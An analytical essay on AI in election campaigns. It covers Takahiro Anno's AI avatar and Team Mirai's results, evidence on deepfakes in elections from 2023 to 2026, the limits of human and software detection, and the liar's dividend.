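Takahiro Anno, the engineer whose avatar answered voters' questions in Tokyo in 2024, has gone furthest in building a campaign around this kind of exchange. The avatar, AI Anno, used GPT-4 with a form of retrieval-augmented generation. According to *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, blu3mo's summary of a discussion among the avatar's developers, it also filtered the search results and checked each answer for invented facts. A synthetic voice delivered the reply on YouTube or by telephone, so older voters could simply call.

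Anno founded the party Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025 and won a seat in Japan's upper house that July. Scrapbox's *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* gives the party's figures for that campaign. In the lower-house election of February 2026, the party also used an AI interviewer that discussed policies with voters and asked about their experience, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

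| Election | Contact through AI | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo governor, 2024 | 8,600 questions answered | More than 150,000 | Fifth of 56 |
| Upper house, 2025 | 24,309 answers and 1,350 phone calls | 1,517,890 | One seat |
| Lower house, 2026 | More than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions | Nearly 4 million | 11 of 465 seats |

The AI conversations can't directly account for these results. Even if every question had come from a different person who then voted for Anno or his party, they would make up about 6% of his vote in 2024, 2% in 2025 and 1% in 2026. More people watched than asked questions, and the 2025 system drew about 272,000 views. The tools also brought Anno press coverage and a reputation for listening, which may have mattered more than the answers.

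Team Mirai also stood out for its policies. In 2026 the major parties promised to cut the sales tax, while Team Mirai wanted to keep it and ease the burden on families in other ways. Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) quotes Anno as arguing that lower social security premiums should come first for the sake of future generations. That position could appeal to the young urban voters who supported the party, whether or not they had used its software. By then Team Mirai had also received about $1 million in public funding, so it no longer lacked resources.

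Sanders and Schneier are sympathetic observers, and they present Team Mirai as proof that technology can strengthen democracy. The party's campaign is good evidence that a party can put AI at the centre of its campaign and still win votes, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason people voted for it. Team Mirai is growing cautiously. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that it plans to limit the number of candidates it runs in the spring 2027 local elections and build a record of passing policies.

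### Whether AI levels the field

Anno's first campaign is also the best example for people who think AI helps outsiders compete. He had no party organisation and no money for advertising, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. Another example, from KSL, is Zohran Mamdani, who used AI chatbots to organise volunteers and attract influencers and became mayor of New York despite establishment opposition. A campaign with two staff members gains more from a free drafting assistant than one that already employs six writers.

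However, better-funded campaigns can use the same tools, and often better ones. According to SoraNews24's *Governor of Tokyo releases official AI version of herself* (2024), Yuriko Koike, the incumbent in the race for governor of Tokyo, released an AI version of herself that presented her achievements in videos. She won a third term. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consulting firms with more than 25 employees paid for enterprise-level or custom AI tools, compared with 14% of firms with five or fewer. In *Democracy in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), the International Republican Institute expects AI to help organisations with few staff but warns that it could widen digital divides, especially for poorer countries.

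Low response rates also favour rich campaigns. At Wisconsin's response rate, a campaign that can afford a million texts gets about 10,000 conversations, and one that can afford 20,000 gets about 200. AI makes each conversation cheaper for both, but the richer campaign still has 50 times as many.

The best evidence on who adopts AI comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who scored each campaign from 0 to 1 on the share of its text and images that appeared AI-made. Incumbents scored 0.014 (about 20%) lower than challengers. Campaigns with about $238,000 scored only 4% higher than those with about $20,000, after allowing for incumbency, party and type of race.

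Challengers therefore seem somewhat keener to use AI, as expected under the levelling argument, and a lack of money does not keep campaigns from using it. But the differences are small, and the scores include the unreliable image results. The study also covered only the top two candidates in each general election, so it left out most of the outsiders whom AI might help most. A campaign with skilled editors may use as much AI as its rivals but leave fewer traces for a detector to find.

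None of this shows that campaigns do better because they use AI. For *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 consultants, vendors and others about the 2024 American campaigns. They note that three presidential hopefuls offered chatbot versions of themselves and that Daniels used her AI caller. All four got wide media coverage, and none won. Long-shot candidates have the most reason to try a stunt, so their defeats are weak evidence about the tools, as is Mamdani's victory. They also got coverage because they were early, and a chatbot won't make the news once many candidates have one.

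Without a fair test, the claim that AI helps outsiders win rests on anecdotes. Researchers could run one by giving AI tools and training to randomly chosen small campaigns and comparing their results with those of similar campaigns without them.

### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

Campaigns also have to consider whether using AI will put voters off. In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans about 15 ways campaigns use it. The table shows, for some of these uses, the share of respondents who were worried and the share who felt the use broke the norms of campaigning.

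| Use of AI | Worried | Saw a broken norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Automated interactions with supporters or volunteers | 68% | 64% |
| Writing campaign material | 63% | 55% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

Survey respondents worried about automated conversation almost as much as about deceptive robocalls, which is a problem for companies that sell AI texting. More than half objected even to transcription, so some of the worry is probably about AI in general rather than how campaigns use it. The survey is also more than two years old, and people have had far more experience with chatbots since.

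Parties do not necessarily lose support when voters disapprove of how they use AI. In June 2024 Jungherr and colleagues told Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by candidates from one of the two main parties. Partisans saw their own side's deception as a violation of norms, but none of the three groups lowered its rating of the party responsible. The study measured opinions of parties, which are hard to change in a polarised country, and an individual candidate might lose more support. In a related experiment, reading about such deception raised support for halting AI development and use altogether to 38%, compared with 29% in the control group.

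Disclosing AI use may hurt candidates. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw a disclosure of AI in campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. Still, in a May 2026 poll that Anchor Change describes, 78% of likely voters said that disclosure of AI-generated content was important to them. Only 12% of the campaign professionals who used AI in material for voters always disclosed it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one disclosure in their search of thousands of campaign web pages, and none in 505 X posts whose images their detector had flagged.

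## Deepfakes in elections: how many, who makes them and what they change

Deepfakes that attack an opponent were among the uses of AI that worried Americans most in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. American campaigns paid to air very few AI-made ads in 2024 and far more in 2026.

### From a fake to a vote

Before a deepfake can change someone's vote, that person has to see it, believe it and think worse of the candidate because of it, and most people don't go through all of these steps.

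In a hypothetical state with 1,000,000 voters, a fake recording of a candidate reaches 10% of them, or 100,000 people. Of those, 30% (30,000) believe it, and 3% of the believers, or 900 people, change their vote because of it. If all 900 switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between them moves by 1,800 votes, or 0.18 percentage points. If they stay home instead, the gap moves by 900 votes.

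Ten times as many fakes will change ten times as many votes only if each one finds new viewers who believe it and vote differently as a result. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites several studies in which fact-checks corrected people's false beliefs but had a negligible effect on their feelings about a candidate or how they meant to vote. Acquiring a false belief may rarely change a vote either, though a bad first impression of an unknown candidate could be an exception.

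Moving 900 votes would not change the result of most elections, but it could change a close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Timing also matters, because a fake released the day before a vote leaves little time for a correction.

False voting instructions are even more dangerous because they work without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the fake recording says that polling day has moved, and a fifth of the 30,000 people who believe it miss the vote. If they would all have voted for the same candidate, that candidate loses 6,000 votes rather than 900.

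### Cases from 2023 and 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had commissioned the call, and later said he had wanted to warn people about the technology. The call did not change the winner, though it may have kept some people at home. Biden won easily on write-in votes, as his name was not on the ballot. The Social Science Research Council lists the call among the real incidents of 2024, along with Russian attempts to interfere in the US election, but concludes that many of the threats people expected did not appear in large volumes.

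Commentators who say a deepfake has swung an election most often cite Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging it. Both said the clip was fake. Slovakia bans campaigning just before an election, which made the clip harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party, Smer, came first.

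Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To create that lead by itself, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If 3% of the people who believed it changed their vote, as in the hypothetical example, almost 2.5 million people would have had to believe it, which is most of those who voted. Even at 10%, it would have taken 740,000. De Nadal and Jančárik argue in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2024) that people who call the deepfake decisive overlook Slovaks' low trust in institutions and the politicians who had long spread disinformation themselves. A smaller effect from the clip is hard to rule out.

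Famous cases are a poor guide to how common deepfakes are, so several teams have tried to count them. Researchers writing for Brookings a few months before the 2024 presidential election reported that their own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A team at Purdue University, which also collected posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017. The Brookings researchers called even this collection nowhere near representative, and each team could count only the deepfakes that somebody had noticed.

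In a December 2024 essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that the deceptive ones could have been made without AI at modest cost, by hiring an editor or a voice actor, so a campaign that wanted a fake could usually have produced one anyway.

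In 2024 the Indonesian party Golkar released a video that nobody could take for a real recording. In it, Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed the party's candidates (Michigan Public, 2024). Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar backed, soon won the presidency, but he had already been ahead in the polls. In the United States, Fortune (2024) found that many AI images were too cartoonish to fool anyone but still useful for spreading falsehoods. Donald Trump's supporters shared AI memes about the baseless story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Viewers could believe the story even if they knew the pictures were artificial.

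Cheapfakes remained more common than deepfakes in 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, found them about seven times as often as AI-made content in its collection of that year's election falsehoods. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, also says that people spreading falsehoods in 2024 relied largely on misrepresented and staged images. Putting a false caption on a real photograph costs nothing, and tests for AI won't catch it because the image isn't AI-made.

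The Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 elections in Europe, according to VICE. This is reassuring about large effects, but an effect as small as the 900 votes in the example would leave hardly any evidence.

### Ireland and the Netherlands in 2025

Days before Ireland's presidential election of October 2025, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It combined two of the most worrying features of election deepfakes, a late release and a false reason not to vote. Connolly quickly denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. A national candidate in a two-way race can reach every newsroom in the country within an hour, which a county council candidate probably can't do.

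The Dutch parliamentary election took place five days later. Shortly before it, journalists revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom had been running a Facebook page with AI-made images discrediting Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Some of the comments underneath contained death threats. Wilders apologised. Both his party and Timmermans's alliance lost seats, so the result doesn't clearly show how the images affected either. The threats were harmful regardless of any effect on the vote.

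### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The best figures on the American midterms come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers identify AI ads from news reports, disclaimers that mention AI and visible signs of AI in the ads they already monitor. They published a first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and a second in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which summarises reporting by Poynter, gives the total after the vote.

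| Count | Known AI ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the vote | – | $187 million | 90% | – | – |

For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had found less than $50,000. Some of the increase since May reflects better searching, because the project's staff had just begun checking ads for AI when they published the first count. But most of the increase must be real. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, said in May that 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April.

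These are minimum figures. Michael Franz, another director, says the team can catch an obvious deepfake, such as an ad in Maine that showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. It misses subtler uses, such as an AI-made crowd or voiceover. The true share of ads with a disclaimer is probably lower than 27%, because a disclaimer is one of the signs the researchers search for, which makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones.

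An AI ad is also not necessarily a deepfake. The count includes everything from AI pictures that replace stock footage of a handshake to a candidate's likeness, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, reports that Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator. So the $187 million was not all spent on deception, and the published totals don't show how much of it paid for fakes of real people saying things they never said.

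The sum is also not large by the standards of American campaigns. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is more than three times what the project had traced to AI ads in all races since the start of the cycle.

The gap between the parties is too wide for the method to explain. In the AAPC survey, Republican consultants were only somewhat more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day, but by October Republicans had sponsored nearly seven times as many of the known AI ads as Democrats. Ridout told Rogelberg that the Republican Party views AI more favourably and that its voters are therefore less likely to object. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans say they use AI because it makes ads cheaper and easier to produce. Trump's habit of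 posting AI images has probably helped make them seem normal.

Democrats have used AI against opponents too. Candidates of both parties did so in the Texas primaries, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has often posted deepfakes mocking Trump. But as of March, the Democrats' national committees had not followed the Republicans' example in their midterm campaigns, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

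Many fears before 2024 concerned anonymous forgers. The Wesleyan data cover paid ads, mostly sponsored by candidates, parties and political groups, so someone who objects to an ad usually knows whom to complain to. The data leave out fakes that spread without payment, including the Russian-linked video described earlier, and therefore can't show whether anonymous forgeries also became more common.

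### The ads against James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, became the most prominent target. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI version of Talarico read out posts he had written on X. The posts were real, but he had never recorded himself reading them. The AI version also made comments that were not in the posts, and the committee did not answer questions about those, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. The committee's spokeswoman told Reuters that Democrats were panicking after hearing "James Talarico's own words". That was half true of the posts, and there was no evidence that the added comments were his.

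In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, released six more AI ads over several days. In one, Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of other people's children. In another, he stood in the street as a dishevelled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Tuquero, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, checked the ads and found that Talarico had said in a 2023 interview that he loved the transgender children who had come to the state capitol to speak up for themselves. Talarico had also said in June 2026 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, nearly the opposite of what the song implied.

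A third ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a group of armed men with tattoos. He had said that the border should have a "giant welcome mat out front" and "a lock on the door", but his critics, including his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, had often left out the lock when they quoted him. AI made the distortion more vivid, but selective quotation was enough to create it.

Paxton's campaign later released its own fake video, showing Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico said that his opponents were lying about him and that he had tried to pass a law banning such videos. Texas already bans them, but only in the 30 days before an election.

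The June ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by the 22nd, and Tuquero reports that one ad had millions of views online. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so one person can account for several. Even if every Facebook impression had gone to a different one of Texas's roughly 18 million registered voters, the ads would have reached fewer than 8% of them there. News outlets then showed the ads to many more people, usually explaining that they were fake.

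Few viewers can have thought the footage of Talarico singing was real, but the ads could still influence votes if viewers accepted the idea behind it, that he holds extreme views on gender. Ridout similarly warns that voters can recognise an ad as AI and still be influenced by its misinformation. Opponents have drawn unflattering cartoons of politicians for centuries, and the more an AI ad resembles a cartoon, the less it differs from an ordinary political attack. The March video is harder to defend because it presented invented remarks alongside real ones in the same realistic style.

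### Whether deepfakes deceive and persuade more than other media

After the March video, the American consumer-rights group Public Citizen said voters have "no realistic way" to recognise such fakes, according to Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal': Senate GOP Uses AI Deepfake to Attack Talarico* (2026). But some political operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real, and that campaigns trying to mislead them risk a backlash.

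Experiments suggest that many people believe deepfakes, but that they believe other falsehoods about as readily. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren to a large sample of Americans, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written report. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed that the events had happened, as did similar shares of those who heard the audio or read the text.

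In the hypothetical state, 30,000 people believed the fake. If 28,000 of them would have believed a written lie that reached the same audience, the deepfake added only the other 2,000 believers, and at 3% that makes 60 votes rather than 900. Video may still reach more people, since people share clips more eagerly than paragraphs. The experiment could not measure this because the researchers chose who saw what.

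Real video is also only slightly more persuasive than text. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues compared genuine political clips with written versions among 7,609 Americans. When people saw the video, they were more confident that the person had really said the words, but their attitudes moved only slightly more.

A deepfake can also influence people who know it is fake. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that an ad's emotional effect can last even when viewers know that it is synthetic. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some of them after a warning that it was fake. The warning helped, but the video still affected judgements of guilt, even among people who said they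 believed the warning. The samples were small and the people in the videos were strangers, so voters who already have a firm opinion of the politician shown may be less affected.

AI ads may also be less effective than ads made by people. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a test by Syracuse University professors and the polling company Ipsos, in which 3,000 American consumers rated ten AI-made commercials and ten made by people. The AI commercials scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness, although only 25% of viewers could identify them as AI with some confidence. They did best with simple messages about a problem and a product that solved it. The study covered brands rather than candidates, and the gap may be smaller for attack ads, which often have simple messages. Still, saving money on production isn't worthwhile if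 the ad costs as much to air and persuades fewer people.

### How well people and software spot fakes

In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers in which people tried to tell deepfakes from genuine media. On average people were right about 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. These tests leave out the clues that people normally use, such as who posted a video and whether any news organisation has reported it. Researchers also tell participants to look for fakes, which voters scrolling through a feed do not usually do.

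Groh and colleagues (2024) presented people with real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump as text, audio or video. Participants judged more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only the transcript, because they relied more on how the speaker sounded and looked than on what was said. The best synthetic voices were harder to detect than human impersonators. As fakes improve and these audio and visual clues disappear, viewers will have to depend more on the source.

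Detection software is better than people at spotting laboratory fakes, but it does much worse on the material that circulates in politics. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, including political deepfakes and real footage. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The best detectors from universities and government scored 74.8% for images and 73.7% for videos. Paid commercial tools generally did better but also struggled, especially with video.

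One reason is that developers train most detectors on sharp, well-lit faces from laboratory collections. The political items were mostly low-resolution, and the platforms had compressed them. Many mixed real and artificial elements, or showed crowds and burning flags rather than a single face. Users can get better results by adjusting how suspicious an item must be before the detector flags it, but most people lack the expertise to do this.

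Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 political videos are fake, and that a detector catches 75% of fakes but wrongly flags 25% of genuine videos. It will flag 15 fakes and 245 genuine videos, so about 94% of its warnings will be wrong. A journalist can use such a tool as a first hint before checking further, but a platform that labelled every flagged video would mislead its users more often than it helped them.

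These tools miss cheapfakes if they look only for signs of AI. Lin and colleagues warn that labels on AI content could make matters worse by suggesting that anything without a label is trustworthy, including a real clip with a false caption.

### What the election results can show

The headline of NPR's post-election report by Javaid stated that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters. This may well be true, since most ads achieve little, but neither the advertising figures nor the election results can establish it. The Wesleyan counts record who paid for the ads and how much they spent, but not what viewers did afterwards.

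An election result alone does not show whether a deepfake worked. A targeted candidate who wins by five points might otherwise have won by seven, and one who loses might have lost anyway. In the May Republican primary in Kentucky's fourth congressional district, AI ads attacked both Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein, as the sources cited in Tuquero's article show, and Gallrein won. Because both leading candidates were targets, a target was almost certain to win, whatever effect the ads had.

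In Texas, the AI ads are a small part of all campaign advertising. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Senate race between 8 and 27 September and another $96 million in the following two weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Only 27% of the later sum supported Talarico. Citizens for Sanity had paid six figures for its June campaign, according to Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), which is less than 0.5% of what advertisers spent in those five weeks. Nobody could tell from the election result alone what effect the June campaign had.

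The results of candidates who starred in their own AI ads are no better a test of whether such ads persuade voters. Pratt and Hilton both lost, but both are Republicans, and Democratic voters far outnumber Republican ones in Los Angeles and in California. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that winning over local voters may not have been the main purpose of Pratt's videos. They spread among online influencers who already supported him, which can bring in donations and followers nationwide. Because an ad can do that without changing any votes, the growth in spending is weak evidence that the ads persuade anyone.

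To measure an ad's effect on votes, researchers would have to show it to randomly chosen voters, or run it in randomly chosen areas, and compare the votes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a similar experiment on political ads in general. Researchers removed them from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign, and found no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. If the average political ad on these platforms has so little effect, an AI ad would have to be far better than average to matter much, and the commercial study suggests it would not be.

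### Why some researchers remain worried

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns older technology. Nearly all the items in the 2024 inventories, and many of the fakes in the experiments, came from tools that could not easily produce a convincing minute of video. By 2026 a small group could make six lifelike videos of a candidate and release them within days, and the main image generators still produced fake election scenes on request. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Tuquero that a similar falsehood would once have required a film studio, and few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

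However, better quality may matter less than this suggests. People already do little better than chance at spotting realistic fakes, and they believe written lies almost as often as fake videos, so more realism can't raise belief much further. Volume is a stronger reason for concern, particularly if candidates have to spend their time denying things. Ridout and others expect this to leave candidates less time to explain what they would do in office, a harm that would not appear in any measure of votes changed.

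Deepfakes may also do the most harm in places where nobody is counting them. Suppose a fake recording of a mayoral candidate spreads through local Facebook groups and reaches 60% of a town's 5,000 voters. At the same rates of belief and vote change as before, it would move 27 votes, and local elections are sometimes decided by smaller margins. The town may have no newspaper to check the recording, and a national inventory would probably miss it. But many voters in a small town know the candidate or somebody who does, so they can check the recording in a way that television viewers in a large state can't.

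Effects this small are extremely hard to measure. In the hypothetical state, the fake changed the votes of 0.9% of the people who saw it. To have a good chance of detecting a change that small in an evenly divided electorate, an experiment would need nearly 50,000 people who saw the fake and as many who did not. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, could not detect it. The same limits apply to benefits, so nobody would detect the effect of a voter guide that helped 900 people vote in line with their views.

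The evidence rules out deepfakes swinging whole electorates by several points and makes a decisive effect unlikely in any particular race, but it doesn't rule out shifts of a few hundred votes. Every American election has hundreds of congressional races and thousands of local ones, so a few will be close enough for such a shift to matter, and it is hard to predict which.

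## Doubt about real evidence, and the cost of the warnings

A deepfake that changes no votes can still do damage if it gives people a reason to doubt real recordings. A politician caught on tape may keep supporters by calling the tape fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Citizens may also come to distrust recordings and news in general, whether true or false. Experiments show that a false claim of fakery can help a politician without lowering trust in the media, although commentators often treat the two effects as one problem.

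Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Walker that he worries more about people dismissing real evidence as a deepfake than about them being duped by AI-made fakes.

### How calling a scandal fake can pay off

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted the liar's dividend in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of an insensitive or embarrassing remark that one of four politicians, two from each party, had really made. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

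Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version played on uncertainty about what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters. In most of the experiments, a control group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

In two of the experiments, some people watched the remark on video while others read a transcript. The table shows how much each response raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In this field, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

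| Evidence of the remark | Date | Response stressing uncertainty | Response blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Among people who read the transcript in 2021, the false claims cut the share who would not support the politician from 44% to 32–34%. Support rose even among members of the other party.

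Video was much harder to deny. The one exception came just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling may have been strong. Participants were also more familiar with deepfakes by then, with only 8% never having heard of them, compared with 22% in 2021. If familiarity is the reason, denying real video will get easier, but one positive result out of four is weak evidence of a trend.

The gain may also owe less to AI than the term suggests. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, a claim of misinformation won more support than an apology did, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes existed. Plain denials may have become more believable now that people have heard of fake news, but the experiment could not test this. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate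 the politician's gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and about 3.0 each after the apology.

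This experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot show that denial works better than saying nothing. Part of the difference may come from damage done by the apology. The deepfake claim made people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but the researchers' figures imply that this accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in perceived leadership. Most participants were students, and few can have known the politicians. Video of a familiar politician would be harder to doubt. Still, the result suggests that politicians can now cast doubt even on video by denying it.

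### The Harris crowd and later cases

On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, held a rally at Detroit's airport. Four days later, Donald Trump claimed on his social network, Truth Social, that a photograph of the crowd was fake. "There was nobody at the plane, and she 'A.I.'d' it," he wrote (GZERO Media, *Trump's crowd-size lies get an AI upgrade*, 2024).

The claim was easy to disprove. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo* (2024), news outlets estimated the crowd at 15,000, and journalists from the Associated Press and other organisations had filmed and photographed it. Poynter (2024) reported that Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, examined the photograph for fact-checkers and found only simple changes, such as adjustments to brightness and contrast.

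According to Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024), in *Disconnected from reality*, an AI-made image of a Harris crowd also circulated, adding to the confusion. The image came from an account that described itself as a parody, but a right-wing influencer claimed that Harris's campaign had created it, in a post that got 3.6 million views.

Nobody measured whether Trump's claim won him any support. In the experiments, politicians denied scandals of their own, whereas Trump attacked evidence of an opponent's popularity. That could do a different kind of harm, because someone who believes that Harris invented her crowds already has a reason to doubt her votes.

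Trump came closer to the classic liar's dividend in September 2025, when a video showed someone throwing an object out of an upstairs White House window. His staff had implied that the video was real, but he called it "probably A.I." (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). According to Sentinel Colorado, he told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

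After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but fact-checkers can't test a claim about unspecified images, and viewers may apply it to genuine ones.

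Doubt can also hurt politicians. In March 2026, during the Iran war, rumours spread that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died and that his government was using AI to hide it (Tuquero, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, 2026). Some users thought a real video showed him with six fingers on one hand. Fact-checkers explained that the apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm, but the chatbot Grok told users that the footage was AI-generated (BOOM, 2026). Netanyahu then posted a video to prove he was alive. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the episode showed that "the risk cuts both ways" (Citizen Lab, *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video*, 2026).

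Real footage can still settle a dispute. In October 2026 a viral audio recording spread the false claim that James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas, had checked into a health care facility. *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) reports that New York Times footage showed him at home with the flu. The footage settled the matter only because enough people still trusted a video from a newspaper. If voters assumed that any video could be fake, an honest candidate would lose the best way to rebut a lie.

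### When people mistake real content for AI

The best-known figures on wrongly doubting real content come from Jacobs and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They randomly sampled 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the 2024 American election and mentioned AI. Users misjudged whether content was authentic in 52% of cases, and they more often mistook real content for AI-made than AI-made content for real. Among posts that discussed AI and the election without mentioning a specific piece of content, about 45% accused a party, candidate or group of voters of systematically using AI to deceive.

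This sample of posts about AI is good evidence that false accusations were common in arguments about AI, but little evidence of how common they were among voters in general. People rarely mention AI when they see an ordinary photograph and accept it as real, so the sample leaves out most correct judgements, and the 52% does not mean that voters misjudge half of what they see.

Some users relied on detection software, which can mislead people even when it works. One X user claimed to have tested a recording of a phone call from President Biden to Harris, and posted a detector result giving a 98% probability that it was AI-made. The post got 5 million views. The company behind the detector said the user had tested a different clip. Other users looked for odd hands or shadows, which also appear in real photographs. Jacobs and colleagues give conflicting figures, 13% and 58%, for how often people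 who misjudged content had tried such methods, so it is unclear how much these methods contributed to the problem.

### Whether fakes and warnings lower trust

A deepfake may leave people unsure rather than deceived. Grohmann and colleagues cite 2020 work by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick suggesting that such uncertainty can lower trust in news. But a politician's claim that an item is fake does not seem to have this effect. Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no different when a politician falsely claimed misinformation than when the politician stayed silent, for either text or video. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporting was accurate.

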